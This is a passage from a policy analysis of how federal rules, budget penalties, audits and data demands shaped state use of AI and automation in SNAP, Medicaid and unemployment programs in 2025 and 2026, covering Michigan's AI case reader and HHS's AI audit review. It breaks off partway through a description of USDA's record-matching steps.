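
In USDA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice published that January, the Service estimated that 20 of the 53 state agencies would each report two major changes a year and that 33 of those 40 changes would qualify. Its earlier estimate was 13 agencies and eight qualifying changes. The Service attributed the rise to bots and to states' greater use of contractors, without saying how much each contributed. By May the total estimate was 14,620 hours of work a year, up from 8,860 (USDA, *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request*, 2026).

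For a single bot, a state needs 70 hours to prepare the notice and 75 for each of four quarterly reports, or 370 hours in a year. At the $73.35 an hour that USDA assumes, that costs about $27,000. The state's share was half when USDA made the estimate. It rose to three quarters, about $20,000, when the federal share of administrative costs fell in October 2026. The expense is small for a tool that saves caseworkers thousands of hours, but it could deter a county from trying a modest one.

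These notices suggest that many states comply with the requirement to report. They do not include the number of requests to use AI, or how many the Service approved or refused. This gap is serious because approval is the only step at which federal officials can stop an AI tool before it reaches a household. A state preparing a request also cannot see which safeguards satisfied the Service in another state, or whether the Service has ever refused a request.

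### Why White House AI rules stop at the grant

Since 2024, memos from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) have set binding rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. The memos require the Social Security Administration to assess and manage the risks if it uses AI to help decide who gets disability benefits, but they place no requirements on a state Medicaid agency that buys the same product for a similar purpose.

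OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10, covers AI that agencies develop, use or buy, or that others develop, use or buy "on behalf of" them. It takes its definition of an agency from a federal statute that covers the executive branch and excludes even the governments of the District of Columbia and the territories. Some people who commented on the draft wanted OMB to extend the rules to state-run programs by adding conditions to federal funding. OMB replied in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024) that federal financial assistance was outside the memo's scope, because the laws behind the memo concerned agencies' own use of AI. OMB thereby rejected the idea behind a possible argument that the memo covers SNAP because states run it on behalf of the Agriculture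 Department.

The Trump administration replaced the memo in April 2025 but kept this limit. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, also requires safeguards for AI with significant effects on people, and a footnote states that the memo "governs only agencies' own use of AI".

A separate rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Procurements by States and Indian Tribes* (2024), requires a state spending federal grant money to follow the same purchasing policies it uses for its own money. The state must also meet a few federal standards on matters such as small businesses, domestic goods and standard contract clauses, but none deals with AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Procurement Guidance for Federal Grants* notes that some agencies have adopted modified versions of the general grant rules. A state can adopt the terms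 OMB tells federal agencies to demand from AI vendors, but its grant does not require it to.

In 2024 OMB encouraged agencies to consider its AI safeguards when they chose criteria for awarding grants. *One Bad NOFO* (2025), a paper on AI governance through grantmaking, gives an example of how this can work (a NOFO is a notice of funding opportunity). After a backlash over the misuse of its crime grants, the Department of Housing and Urban Development banned automated surveillance in future grants. The paper treats this ability to set conditions in advance as the agencies' key power, since they rarely take money back afterward.

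The method suits discretionary grants, where officials choose the recipients. Medicaid and SNAP have no competition to attach criteria to, because any state that meets the program's terms is entitled to the money. HHS or USDA would have to put safeguards in a regulation or make them a condition of prior approval for computer systems, and neither White House memo required that.

### What survived the revocation

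President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. The revocation ended the order's instructions to the two departments but did not cancel what they had already published, because, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains, it did not address agency actions taken under the order. A second order, signed three days later, began a review of those actions. M-24-10 stayed in effect for about ten weeks after the revocation, until OMB replaced it.

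The April documents lost the order, and USDA's framework also lost M-24-10, the OMB memo from which it took its definition of rights-impacting AI and its list of uses presumed to fall under that definition. When OMB rescinded the memo, it replaced the category with "high-impact AI", so the framework's main category no longer matched federal policy. *What Does Artificial Intelligence Mean for SNAP* (2024), a December fact sheet from FRAC, had presented the framework as USDA's response to the order, which ended less than two months later. A list of AI risk frameworks that APHSA gave state agencies in August 2025 included several federal documents but neither of the April ones. APHSA called the list incomplete, so the omission is only weak evidence that states had stopped relying on them.

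Revoking the order also removed the presidential pressure for further rules. HHS had planned to use the year to April 2025 to consider clearer guidance on appeals, generative AI and when people must be able to reach a human. USDA's program offices were supposed to seek wider notice and approval requirements.

The SNAP memo survived because most of it did not depend on the order. The notice requirement comes from the regulation on major changes that followed the 2008 farm bill. The merit-staff rule and the power to grant waivers and demonstration projects also predate the order.

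The approval requirement for AI was the exception, because the Service had cited the order in explaining it. Officials kept the requirement and gave their own reasons, so a later letter could withdraw it. If that happened, the Service could no longer refuse a state's AI tool, but the state would still have to give notice of any tool that took over a substantial amount of merit staff's work and file quarterly reports.

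The Labor Department's 2023 letter on access to unemployment insurance had a similar mix of old duties and new advice, but the department rescinded it. The outcomes differed partly because the SNAP memo helps states adopt automation and identifies tools they can use without asking, while the Labor letter mainly told states to look for unequal results.

### Fragmented or voluntary

State agencies and people who want stronger protections object to federal guidance on AI for different reasons. APHSA has called for coordination among federal agencies so that states get "consistent messaging". For example, a state that runs SNAP and Medicaid on one eligibility system might want an AI tool that summarizes a family's file for the caseworker. HHS listed summarizing case files as a starting point for staff among the uses unlikely to affect anyone's rights, depending on the circumstances. The Food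 and Nutrition Service requires approval for any AI that is not on its list, and case summaries aren't on it. The state therefore has to explain how it will control bias and audit the tool for the family's SNAP case, but it may need no federal permission for their Medicaid case unless the purchase is large enough to require prior approval.

The people who asked OMB to attach AI safeguards to federal funding saw the opposite problem, that states can ignore most of what Washington has written. In three focus groups from APHSA's own research, 13 current or recent SNAP participants wanted to know how and why an agency was using AI and what would happen to their data. They agreed that people should always have a clear way to opt out. The groups were small and mostly urban, so they are weak evidence of what SNAP households in general think. Both April documents recommended notice and an opt-out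 but made neither binding. The SNAP memo, which does have an approval step, doesn't require notice or an opt-out either.

A single binding standard for SNAP and Medicaid would address both complaints, but it would be harder to write than either side implies. USDA and HHS work under different statutes, and only SNAP has a merit-staff rule that officials have used to limit automation in this way. A common standard could still cover notice, testing and the audit of individual decisions, which raise the same questions in both programs.

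AI added to software a state already has would be hard to detect under either the present memo or a common standard. APHSA reports that many of the uses agencies are exploring are features of office software they already own and need little extra money. USDA warned in its framework that vendors might include AI nobody had requested. An agency that doesn't know about a new feature won't ask for approval to use it, so a federal reviewer who sees only requests won't learn about it either.

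### Changes in 2026

SNAP's rules for automation changed only slightly in 2026. In January, the Service updated its paperwork estimates and still cited the 2024 memo as the source of the reporting on bots. In March, USDA's *Modifying the FNS Instruction 113-1* (2026) announced changes to the nutrition programs' civil rights instruction to keep it in line with current law and executive orders. That instruction may affect how officials judge a state's explanation of bias. On June 1, the Service became the Food and Nutrition Administration, according to USDA's website.

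Neither CMS's August request for information on Medicaid systems nor the Labor Department's withdrawal of its 2023 letter set a rule for AI.

In May, USDA invited states to test using contractors for certification work, which is the change most likely to affect AI in SNAP. Under the automation memo, a state need only give notice before using a bot for something that the eligibility system or contractors may already do. If USDA later lets contractors certify households generally, a state could argue that it need only give notice before using a bot for the same work. An AI model would still need approval, but a rule-based program like MiDAS might not.

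## New penalties and the spread of AI tools, 2025 and 2026

Federal advice on AI left most decisions to the states, but in July 2025 Congress gave them a strong financial reason to use AI. The 2025 budget law will charge most states for part of their SNAP benefits if their payment error rates are too high. It also requires states to check, at application and renewal, whether millions of adults on Medicaid are working or exempt. Neither provision requires AI, but agencies have since begun using it to look for mistakes in SNAP cases, and some plan to use it for the Medicaid checks.

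### What a state will owe for SNAP

Starting on October 1, 2027, the share of SNAP benefit costs each state pays will depend on its payment error rate. The last column of the table shows where the fiscal 2025 rates put each state, according to *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families* by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a think tank that wants Congress to repeal the cost-sharing requirement.

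| Payment error rate | State's share of benefits | Yearly bill for a state that issues $2 billion | Who was there in fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% | Nothing | 9 states, U.S. Virgin Islands |
| 6% to 7.99% | 5% | $100 million | 6 states |
| 8% to 9.99% | 10% | $200 million | 16 states |
| 10% to 13.32% | 15% | $300 million | 13 states, Guam |
| 13.33% or more | 15%, after a delay | Nothing at first | 6 states, District of Columbia |

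The amount a state owes rises in steps with its payment error rate. A state that issues $2 billion in benefits pays nothing at 5.99 percent and $100 million at 6 percent, although the two rates differ by only $200,000 in wrongly paid benefits. At 11 percent it pays $300 million, compared with at most $10 million under the older penalty formula.

Because reviewers estimate the rate from a sample, chance will determine what some states pay. Suppose a state's true rate is 7 percent and the estimate has a standard error of 1.1 points, the average that Bauer and Schanzenbach calculated. The state has about an 18 percent chance of a measured rate below 6 percent, in which case it pays nothing, and the same chance of a measured rate of 8 percent or more, in which case it pays $200 million.

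For the first year, fiscal 2028, a state can choose between its 2025 and 2026 rates. After that the law uses the rate from three years earlier, so the 2026 rate determines what a state pays in 2029. By July 2026 states had made most of the decisions that reviewers would sample for the 2026 rate. USDA will publish that rate by June 30, 2027, one day before most states begin the budget year in which they must start paying.

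The state share of administrative costs rose from 50 to 75 percent in October 2026, a year before the first bills. Maryland estimated that its share would rise from about $115 million to $172.5 million a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *Maryland looks to AI as SNAP rules tighten*. Administrative budgets pay for the caseworkers and software that prevent errors. In North Carolina, where the legislature didn't replace the lost federal funds, counties expect to pay $52 million more in the next year.

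States still have good reason to spend on accuracy. If a $10 million tool lowered the error rate from 8 percent to just under 8 percent in a state that issues $2 billion in benefits a year, the state would pay $7.5 million for the tool and save $100 million a year in benefit costs. Even a tool with a modest chance of working could seem worth the price.

### The delay for the highest error rates

Shortly before the law passed, senators added an exception that delays the charge for states with the worst rates. It applies if a state's rate multiplied by 1.5 is at least 20 percent, which means a rate of at least 13.33 percent. A rate that high in fiscal 2025 postpones the charge to fiscal 2029, and a rate that high in fiscal 2026 postpones it to fiscal 2030.

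A state that issues $2 billion in benefits and lowers its rate from 13.4 to 13.2 percent in 2026 could therefore owe $300 million in 2029 that it would have avoided at the higher rate. Five states had rates above the threshold for the delay in 2024 and fell below it in 2025. New York's rate was 13.18 percent, about 0.15 points too low for the delay, and the state faces a bill of roughly $1.15 billion. New Jersey cut its rate by more than half, from 14.33 to 6.86 percent, and may owe about $100 million. Illinois, at 14.67 percent, keeps its delay for 2028, but if its 2026 rate falls to 13 percent, it will owe around $650 million for 2029.

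Critics worry that the exception encourages states to make mistakes, as CBPP's *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance* notes. The older penalty still applies, but it does little to offset that incentive. A state with a 13.4 percent error rate that issues $2 billion in benefits would owe about $15 million under it. The 2025 rates can't show whether any state has responded to the exception, because the law took effect more than three quarters of the way through that fiscal year. In 2026, a state near the exception's threshold had a reason to delay an accuracy project, and it could have done so without telling anyone to make an error.

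### Error rates and falling participation

The national SNAP payment error rate for fiscal 2025 was 10.62 percent, down from 10.93 percent the year before. Overpayments accounted for 9.28 percentage points and underpayments for 1.33. Fox 4 News reported in June 2026 that the wrong payments totaled $10.1 billion. That month, Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins called the rates proof that "state accountability is severely lacking in SNAP".

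Participation has changed much more than the error rate. According to CBPP, the number of people receiving SNAP fell by more than 4.5 million between the law's passage and July 2026. CBPP estimates from 19 states' data that at least 1.5 million of them were children. Congress intended some of this decline, since the law extended the program's work requirement to more adults and ended eligibility for some immigrants. The 43-day government shutdown in the autumn of 2025 also delayed benefits and took up caseworkers' time.

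CBPP argues that states also drove eligible people away to protect their error rates. Denying an eligible family does not raise the rate, and each family that leaves reduces the benefit costs the state will have to share. Its strongest example is Arizona, which for a time refused applicants who could not document who lived with them, even when there was no reason to doubt them. Some applicants said the agency wanted a signed statement from someone outside the household. The number of Arizonans on SNAP fell by more than half in ten months.

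Early Arizona figures support CBPP's view that the tougher work requirement was not the main cause of the fall in SNAP enrollment. Between July and November 2025, adult enrollment fell by 24.5 percent and child enrollment by 26.3 percent. If the work requirement had been the main cause, adult enrollment should have fallen faster. The figures don't separate the effect of the new paperwork from that of a staff shortage, though, because Arizona had laid off hundreds of eligibility workers shortly before. Arizona is also an extreme case, and CBPP has no comparable breakdown of causes for the whole country. Illinois and Georgia now make most households renew twice as often, which will probably cause more eligible people to lose benefits by missing a deadline.

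### Which errors count

Software can apply a new rule only after someone has explained it, and a federal lawsuit over that problem may change how much some states owe. SNAP regulations give states a grace period after a change in the law, so reviewers don't count errors caused by the change until 120 days after the deadline for implementing it.

USDA decided that the budget law's changes took effect when the president signed it on July 4, 2025, so the grace period ended on November 1. It sent states guidance on immigrants' eligibility on October 31. Twenty-one states and the District of Columbia sued in November. The guidance had also wrongly excluded some lawful permanent residents. USDA issued clarifications on December 9 and corrected them the next day.

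Judge Mustafa Kasubhai of the federal court in Oregon ruled for the states on December 15, saying that the October guidance had "contributed to the confusion", according to Courthouse News. His order moved the grace period for the immigration changes to December 10, 2025, through April 9, 2026. USDA's *Additional Non-Citizen Variance Exclusion Period for Select States* (2026), which told those states how to apply the order, is dated April 14, five days after the period ended. It provides no exclusion for a state that carried out the changes after April 9. Reviewers keep cases covered by the exclusion in the sample but leave the errors out of the calculation.

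In a sample of 1,000 households with an average benefit of $340, wrongly keeping ten households on SNAP adds one percentage point to a state's error rate. If the state issues $2 billion in benefits and is near a threshold, those ten cases could cost it $100 million. The memo covered only the states that had sued, so the same mistake in January 2026 counted against Ohio but not against Michigan.

The federal government appealed the December order in February (Oregon Department of Justice, *SNAP Benefits for Refugees and Asylees*). On September 17, 2026, Kasubhai made his decision permanent. He found USDA's deadline unlawful for the immigration rules and for other changes to SNAP calculations (Illinois Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Raoul Wins Permanent Block of Trump Administration's SNAP Penalties*, 2026). The states won on every claim (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney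 General Ellison wins lawsuit against Trump Administration's illegal attempt*, 2026). The judge said the guidelines had put states "in an impossible situation" (Smotrich-Barr, *Michigan and 21 other states win suit against Trump's USDA*, 2026).

North Carolina had said that $425 million was at risk, according to WSOC-TV's *Judge blocks changes that threatened $425M in NC SNAP funds* (2026). That is close to the $438 million CBPP projected the state would owe each year at its 2024 error rate of 10.21 percent. At the state's 2025 rate of 7.36 percent, CBPP expects it to owe about $140 million.

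The ruling also matters for AI tools that check cases against policy. Some states relied on the incomplete October guidance and cut off people who were still eligible. A case-reading tool loaded with the same guidance would have flagged correct payments to lawful permanent residents as errors in every such case it read. If a state records which version of a policy the tool used, staff can find and reverse the affected decisions.

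### Checking work for Medicaid

The Medicaid work requirement applies to adults aged 19 to 64 who qualify through the 2010 expansion, which covered about 20 million people in fiscal 2025, or through a similar waiver. Each month they must show 80 hours of work, community service or a work program, at least half-time study, or an income of at least $580, which is 80 hours' pay at the federal minimum wage. Those exempt include pregnant women, people the state counts as medically frail, and parents of children 13 or younger.

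CMS's *Medicaid Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals Interim Final Rule* (2026), a summary of the rule issued on June 1, sets out what a state must do:

1. It works out whether the person must meet the requirement or is exempt.
2. It checks whether the person has met the requirement, when she applies and again when she renews. A state can choose to check more often.
3. If it can't confirm this, it sends a notice of noncompliance and gives the person 30 days to prove that she complied or is exempt.
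4. If she does not, it can refuse or end her coverage. She can reapply at any time.

*CMS finalizes framework for Medicaid work rules*, from Becker's Payer Issues, explains that in the second step the state must check the data available to it before asking the person for anything. This helps people with ordinary jobs, since wage records alone can show that a woman who works 60 hours a month at $10 an hour earns $600 and so qualifies. But a man who volunteers 80 hours a month at a food bank has no wage record and will have to send proof.

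Wage data can also mislead. Suppose a woman earned $1,500 in January and nothing in February or March, in a state that requires only one month of compliance between renewals. She met the requirement in January, but if the state has only her employer's quarterly total and spreads it evenly, she appears to have earned $500 a month and failed the requirement in all three. Michigan's MiDAS system produced the same error with unemployment claims. Here the notice and the 30 days apply however the state reached its finding, so she would have a chance to correct it if she received the letter and had kept her pay stubs.

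CMS is building its own checking tool, Emmy, short for Eligibility Made Easy. Becker's Payer Issues describes it as a federally run electronic service that would show states whether a person is subject to the requirement and has met it. CMS also has an Emmy app that collects information and documents from applicants. CMS's *Eligibility made easy* reports that numerous states have piloted the app successfully and that any state can use its open-source code. The team is working with nine states and the District of Columbia. States and advocates can inspect the code to see how the app handles a document, which is rarely possible with a vendor's product. The quality of the federal service's answers will still depend on the records it uses.

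States had seven months between the rule and the original deadline of January 1, 2027. Danny Mintz of Code for America, a nonprofit that helps governments with technology, said in StateScoop's *Can AI help states prepare for Medicaid changes coming in 2027?* that he has seen states take nine months just to change the text on their systems. Pradhan and Liss (2026) reported in *Trump's Medicaid Work Rules Force States To Scrap Plans and Rework Systems* that the rule also disrupted months of work states had already done on their eligibility systems. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, argued that the late changes would push states into untested solutions and urged CMS to delay.

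On November 13, 2026, CMS offered states a grace period for Medicaid work requirements. States that accept can test and improve their systems until June 30, 2027, without denying or ending coverage for noncompliance, according to *Trump administration delays enforcement of Medicaid work requirements for six months* (Landi, 2026). Days later, News From The States (2026) reported in *States struggle to impose new Medicaid work rules, even with 6-month reprieve* that agencies were still having trouble carrying out the requirements. CMS made the offer before anyone lost coverage for missing the requirement, whereas SNAP agencies had to go to court for a usable grace period.

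The grace period would be most useful if states ran the full check on real cases, recorded whom the system would have removed, and had staff investigate a sample of them. This would let them estimate wrongful removals before the system removed anyone. CMS says the rule is meant to make eligibility decisions auditable and give it data for oversight, and it can require corrective action from states that fail to report. But the number of removals alone would not show how many were mistakes, as CMS found with the household fault in 2023.

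Starting in fiscal 2030, the 2025 budget law limits waivers of a longstanding financial penalty for Medicaid errors. Medicaid law bars federal payment for the part of a state's erroneous excess payments that is above 3 percent of its spending on care, but the Secretary of Health and Human Services has been able to waive the loss for a state that tried in good faith to comply. A state that spends $10 billion on care, makes $500 million in erroneous excess payments, and receives a 60 percent match would be $200 million over the threshold and, without a waiver, would lose about $120 million in federal funds. The measure counts payments for ineligible people and overpayments but not wrongful terminations, so states would have a stronger financial incentive to avoid overpaying than to avoid wrongly dropping people, as they already do in SNAP.

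### What the new tools do

Michigan has adopted an AI case reader, the clearest example of a tool meant to help a state avoid the SNAP penalty. Employees of its health and human services department can review only a small number of cases by hand before benefits go out. The department's chief operating officer, David Knezek, told state senators that the tool would go through every case line by line and pick out those most likely to contain an error, according to the Daily Press article *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns*. The case reader runs on Vertex AI, Google's platform for building AI models. A separate tool reads documents such as pay stubs and enters the figures, which employees can check.

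A department spokeswoman said that staff remain responsible for every decision and that the software flags discrepancies for them. She also said that the state restricts access to applicants' data and tells applicants that it may verify their information through data matching and review. Applicants would not learn from that notice that an AI model had read their files.

At its 2025 error rate of 9.89 percent, Michigan would pay about $300 million in fiscal 2028. If its 2026 rate reached 10 percent, it would pay about 50 percent more in 2029.

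Knezek also said the tool could target the cases "most likely for fraud", which is much harder than finding errors. Suppose a tool reads 100,000 cases, catches 80 percent of the bad ones and wrongly flags 10 percent of the good ones. If 10,000 cases contain a payment error, it flags 8,000 of them along with 9,000 correct cases, so nearly half of its flags are right. If 1,000 cases involve fraud, it flags 800 of them along with 9,900 innocent households, so about 93 percent of its flags are wrong. Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, told reporters that because fraud is rare, developers have little data to learn from and their tools make many mistakes. She also asked how well the state had tested the tool, which the department's assurances about privacy and staff responsibility do not address.

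Maryland's work is at an earlier stage. The state won more than $2.6 million in grants over two years for AI projects in several agencies. One project, shared with other states, will develop and test tools to streamline work verification for SNAP and Medicaid. Officials have not said that the tools will reduce errors or costs, the Washington Examiner reported. The grants pay for development and testing before any wider use, which gives officials time to find out whether they do.

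In Riverside County, California, an AI assistant from Nava Labs warns caseworkers about missing or apparently incorrect information while they are helping someone enroll, according to Route Fifty's *Nonprofit playbook looks to help SNAP leaders manage payment error rates*. Caseworkers can check a warning more easily at that point than after the case is finished, because the applicant is there to answer. Florida's 2027 budget includes money for an AI system to check SNAP eligibility, Axios reported. The state's 2025 error rate of 12.97 percent could cost it about $900 million a year.

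KFF's *An Early Look at Policy Decisions* reports that six states intended to use AI in Medicaid to process documents, match data and support eligibility staff, and that state officials worried many new products were untested. Code for America sees value in using AI to pull information from documents and fill in case files, but considers it too risky to let software make final decisions without human intervention. Jenn Thom, who works on data science there, said in a webinar that generative AI is the wrong choice for a figure that must be exactly right, such as an account balance. Monthly income in a SNAP case must also be exact, so a state that lets a model read pay stubs needs an employee or a conventional program to check the arithmetic.

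Much of the available help with payment accuracy involves no AI. The nonprofit U.S. Digital Response wrote its *SNAP Payment Accuracy Playbook* (2026) after working with three states and interviewing officials in five others. The playbook concentrates on changes that a state can test within weeks or months without expensive technology. Caseworkers often use more than a dozen systems and manuals for a single case, and one caseworker had more than 2,000 assigned tasks. The group found that wages and salaries account for 43 percent of wrong payments. Its remedies include displaying the pay stub next to the box where the worker types the income, flagging blank fields, and marking which parts of a case have changed. An agency can check these fixes far more easily than a model's judgment, although the playbook does not establish how much each one lowers the error rate.

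De Liban, the lawyer who fought the Arkansas care algorithm, told Axios that nobody on the state's staff could explain how it worked until more than a year and a half after it went into use. He wants agencies either to vet such tools properly or to do without them. Amanda Renteria, who runs Code for America, suggested starting in small counties and watching for sharp drops in eligibility. That advice is sound, but it would have been hard to follow in Arizona, where participation was already collapsing for other reasons. Agencies would need to compare a county using a new tool with similar counties not using it.

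### Did the penalties cause the adoption?

The best national evidence is a survey of state SNAP agencies that the Urban Institute, a research organization, and APHSA ran in May and June 2026. Of the thirty-nine states that answered, thirty-two were using or considering AI or automation to reduce payment errors. Sixteen already had tools that flagged high-risk cases for extra review, and another fifteen were considering them.

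Some facts suggest that the penalties drove the spread of AI tools. Michigan's department cited the budget law in explaining its case reader. In all 39 states, the legislature had approved, or was strongly considering, money, staff or systems in response to the law. Allison Buffett of the Bipartisan Policy Center told Axios that the law had helped push state government into the AI era. The tools also make financial sense, since even an expensive one costs far less than paying a 5 percent share of benefits in a large state.

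But the survey covered what states were doing to reduce errors, so it can't show what they would have done without the law. It also groups states that are considering a simple bot with states that use a machine-learning model on every case. States were using bots before the law passed, and Michigan had used document-reading software for several years. New Hampshire has been adding AI to unemployment insurance, where the budget law's SNAP charges do not apply.

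APHSA could test whether the penalties sped up AI adoption by using the answers it already has and asking when each state adopted its tools. It published only totals, but it could compare states that owe nothing at their current error rates with states that face large bills. If both groups adopted AI at the same pace after July 2025, the penalties probably mattered little. The comparison would be imperfect, because a state like Nebraska, with an error rate of 5.90 percent, owes nothing now but could owe about $20 million after one bad sample. Until someone does this, the most reasonable reading is that states would have adopted some AI anyway, and that the penalties made them adopt it faster and use it on payment errors.

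The survey gives firmer evidence of what states gave up. Fifteen states had reduced their focus on paying benefits on time, and 14 had paused other improvements to their systems. Twenty-nine were relying less on applicants' own statements or considering doing so, which usually means asking for more documents. When asked about the coming charges, 16 named a hiring freeze or hiring cuts as a risk, 11 named narrower eligibility policies, and four named pausing or leaving SNAP.

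USDA's rates for fiscal 2026, due by the end of June 2027, will be the first to cover a full year under the law. They will be weak evidence of whether AI works, because most states also retrained staff and changed how they interview applicants, and the Oregon ruling affects which errors count in some states. A state could learn more by having its case reader examine a random half of its cases and comparing the errors reviewers later find in each half. It could also run the software on denied applications to look for eligible families. The 2025 law does not reward this search, and each eligible family found would add to the benefits the state must help pay for.

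## Data demands, audits and threats to withhold money, 2025 and 2026

The SNAP charges in the 2025 budget law depend on a sample of roughly a thousand cases in each state. During 2025 and 2026, the Agriculture Department also demanded the records of every SNAP recipient since 2020, the health department used AI to search years of state audits, and CMS held back more than $2 billion in Medicaid payments over suspected fraud. State audits are the oldest of these checks and the only one that can cover all three benefit programs.

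### The single audit

Congress passed the Single Audit Act in 1984 so that one yearly audit could cover all of a state's federal money. The act applies to anyone who spends at least $1 million a year in federal funds, a threshold that was $750,000 until recently, according to OMB's *Compliance Supplement* (2025). Every state spends far more than that. The auditor is usually a state official who works independently of the agencies, although some states hire private accountants. The Michigan Office of the Auditor General (2026) issued its report for the year that ended in September 2025 on June 25, 2026, five days before the deadline.

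The process, most of which HHS describes on its audit page, has six steps:

1. The auditor picks which federal programs to examine, based on their size and risk. OMB designates Medicaid as high risk, according to Feldesman's *OMB Releases 2025 Compliance Supplement for Single Audits* (2025).
2. The auditor tests each chosen program against the compliance supplement, a federal manual that ran to 2,208 pages in 2025. It covers 12 areas, such as eligibility, allowable costs and reporting, but auditors test at most six for any one program, according to the Washington Office of Financial Management's *2025 OMB Compliance Supplement released*.
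3. The auditor writes up each failure as a finding. If the state spent federal money wrongly, the finding includes a "questioned cost".
4. The state adds a plan to correct the failures and files the report within nine months of the end of its fiscal year.
5. The federal agency has six months to issue a decision on each finding, including whether the state must repay anything.
6. The state reports on unresolved findings in its next audit, and the auditor checks what it reports.

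In Medicaid, the supplement's test of computer systems concerns security. States must analyze the risks whenever they change a system significantly and must review its physical security, data security and personnel practices every two years. ProcurementExpress' *Finding 502557 (2023-001)*, a copy of one auditor's finding, reproduces this rule and reports that the agency had neither implemented nor tested its security plan. Florida's auditors wanted stronger controls on who could log in to the state's Medicaid system, according to ProcurementExpress' *Finding 1202609 (2025-037)*.

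For SNAP, recent supplements have also had auditors check that the state's system holds the information needed to decide eligibility and stops benefits when a household's certification expires. For unemployment insurance, they have covered how the state handles overpayments and whether it charges the 15 percent fraud penalty.

These tests leave out most of what matters about an AI tool. None requires the auditor to measure how often software rejects eligible people. A questioned cost is money the state should not have spent, so wrongly denying someone benefits does not create one. An auditor could check a system's passwords and backup plans without learning that an AI model was reading the applications.

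OMB could add a test for AI in a new edition of the Compliance Supplement, but the last two have been late. The 2025 supplement, normally due in May, came out in November. As of September 9, 2026, OMB had not released the 2026 supplement, even in draft (Winter, 2026, *Delay in 2026 OMB Compliance Supplement Release*). Auditors cannot finish single audits for fiscal years that ended on or after June 30, 2026, until OMB publishes it.

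Audit findings often stay unresolved from one annual audit to the next. In April 2025, North Carolina's auditor reported four findings about the state health department. That October, the department's own auditors considered one of them resolved (NC Department of Health and Human Services, 2025). The federal HHS has found serious weaknesses that states and other grantees left uncorrected for at least three years, and in some cases five or more.

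### Searching old audits with AI

On May 21, 2026, HHS announced the Audit Enforcement and Risk Oversight initiative, or AERO. In letters to all 50 governors and state treasurers, it said it would no longer tolerate late audits and unresolved findings. HHS said it was using "next-generation AI analytical tools" to examine at least five years of single audits in every state. Hundreds of its grantees had not filed audits, and some were more than two years late.

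HHS said that if states refused to correct their failures, it could withhold payments until they did, disallow the costs, end the award or deny future money. It already had all of these powers. Gustav Chiarello, the department's chief financial officer, said states and grantees had previously "faced little to no consequences".

HHS did not explain in the announcement how the tool decides that findings from different years describe the same failure. Matching them is difficult because auditors reword findings and states often fix only part of a problem. Awesome Capital's *HHS launches AI-powered audit crackdown on states, grantees* (2026), a blog's copy of a trade-press story, cites a Wall Street Journal report that HHS built the tool partly with ChatGPT.

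Lawyers at the firm Polsinelli criticized the initiative the next day in *HHS's AERO Initiative* (2026), published in the National Law Review. They argued that HHS should have invited public comment first, that it had ignored its own standards for AI, and that a court would be unlikely to accept an unexplained AI result as a reasoned decision. They advised hospitals to request the tool's validation studies before answering any letter.

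The firm's last point is weaker than it looks because it relies partly on OMB's rescinded memo M-24-10 and HHS's voluntary 2024 plan for public benefits. The replacement memo governs HHS's own AI, but HHS could argue that sorting audit reports does not affect people significantly enough to trigger the memo's strictest rules. HHS can also avoid the argument about unexplained results by citing the auditor's original finding when it penalizes a state. The AI would then affect only which states HHS looks at first.

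Kentucky's state auditor tested 43 cases of federally supported payments to adoptive families for the year that ended in June 2024 and found errors in two. The questioned costs came to $11,701, which implied about $3.3 million in wrong claims when projected across the whole program. On July 6, 2026, HHS upheld the finding but did not pursue the $11,701, because the state had corrected its claim. HHS sought none of the projected amount and asked the next auditor to check that the fix had worked. If Kentucky filed its audit on time, the decision was about nine months late.

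That August, the state auditor, Allison Ball, a Republican, sent the decision to the Democratic governor, Andy Beshear. She described the outcome as a penalty that HHS had deferred because staff cooperated, and warned him that the state would lose critical federal money if he kept dismissing her audits (Kentucky Auditor of Public Accounts, 2026). HHS's own wording was milder, and its decision concerned a small program unrelated to SNAP, Medicaid or unemployment insurance. But state auditors can now point to a federal threat when agencies ignore them, which may prompt repairs even if HHS never withholds money.

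### The demand for SNAP records

In March 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14243, directing federal agencies to obtain full access to data from state programs that receive federal money, including data held by contractors. In May Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins told states to hand over their SNAP records. The department wanted data going back to January 2020 on every member of each household, including names, birth dates, Social Security numbers, immigration status, addresses, income, rent and benefit card numbers.

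Twenty-two states sued, and Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal court in San Francisco blocked the demand in 2025, according to AP's *A judge says she’ll rule that the US still cannot force states*. By December, 28 states and Guam were sharing their data. They included Nevada, the only state in the lawsuit without a Democratic governor. Kansas refused to share its data but did not join the lawsuit.

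The department then told the remaining states that they could lose the federal money that helps them run SNAP if they did not agree before December 24. Pennsylvania could lose about $130 million a year under the lower federal share that took effect in October 2026. In a 16-page reply on December 8, the states' lawyers argued that the court's order already barred the cut, as Previti (2025) reported in *Pennsylvania makes joint demand for SNAP data safeguards*. The department had also offered new rules for protecting the data, but the states rejected them.

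The threat seems to have had no effect. USDA's preliminary report on the data, published in May 2026, lists 29 participating agencies, the same number as in December (USDA 2026). Those agencies served about 18.6 million of the 41.6 million people on SNAP, or 45 percent.

At a hearing in April 2026, Chesney said she intended to bar the government from acting on the letters it had sent the previous year. The government had argued that her first order did not cover its newer demands. In June the Justice Department turned to other courts, suing Kentucky, Michigan, Minnesota and Pennsylvania for their SNAP records, according to Law360's *Feds Sue Mich., Other States For Not Sharing SNAP Records*. It asked for injunctions requiring the states to hand over the last five years of applicant data, Carmody (2026) reported in *Trump administration asks court for SNAP judgment against the state of Michigan*.

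In October a federal judge in Michigan paused the suit there, saying that the court in the earlier California case should rule first on the same legal question, according to Law360's *Feds' Mich. SNAP Records Fight Paused Pending Calif. Ruling*.

### How the matching works and how it goes wrong

The Agriculture Department checks the records in four steps:

1. Staff load each state's file and convert it to a common format, with one row for each active recipient. They write separate procedures for each state because states store the data so differently.
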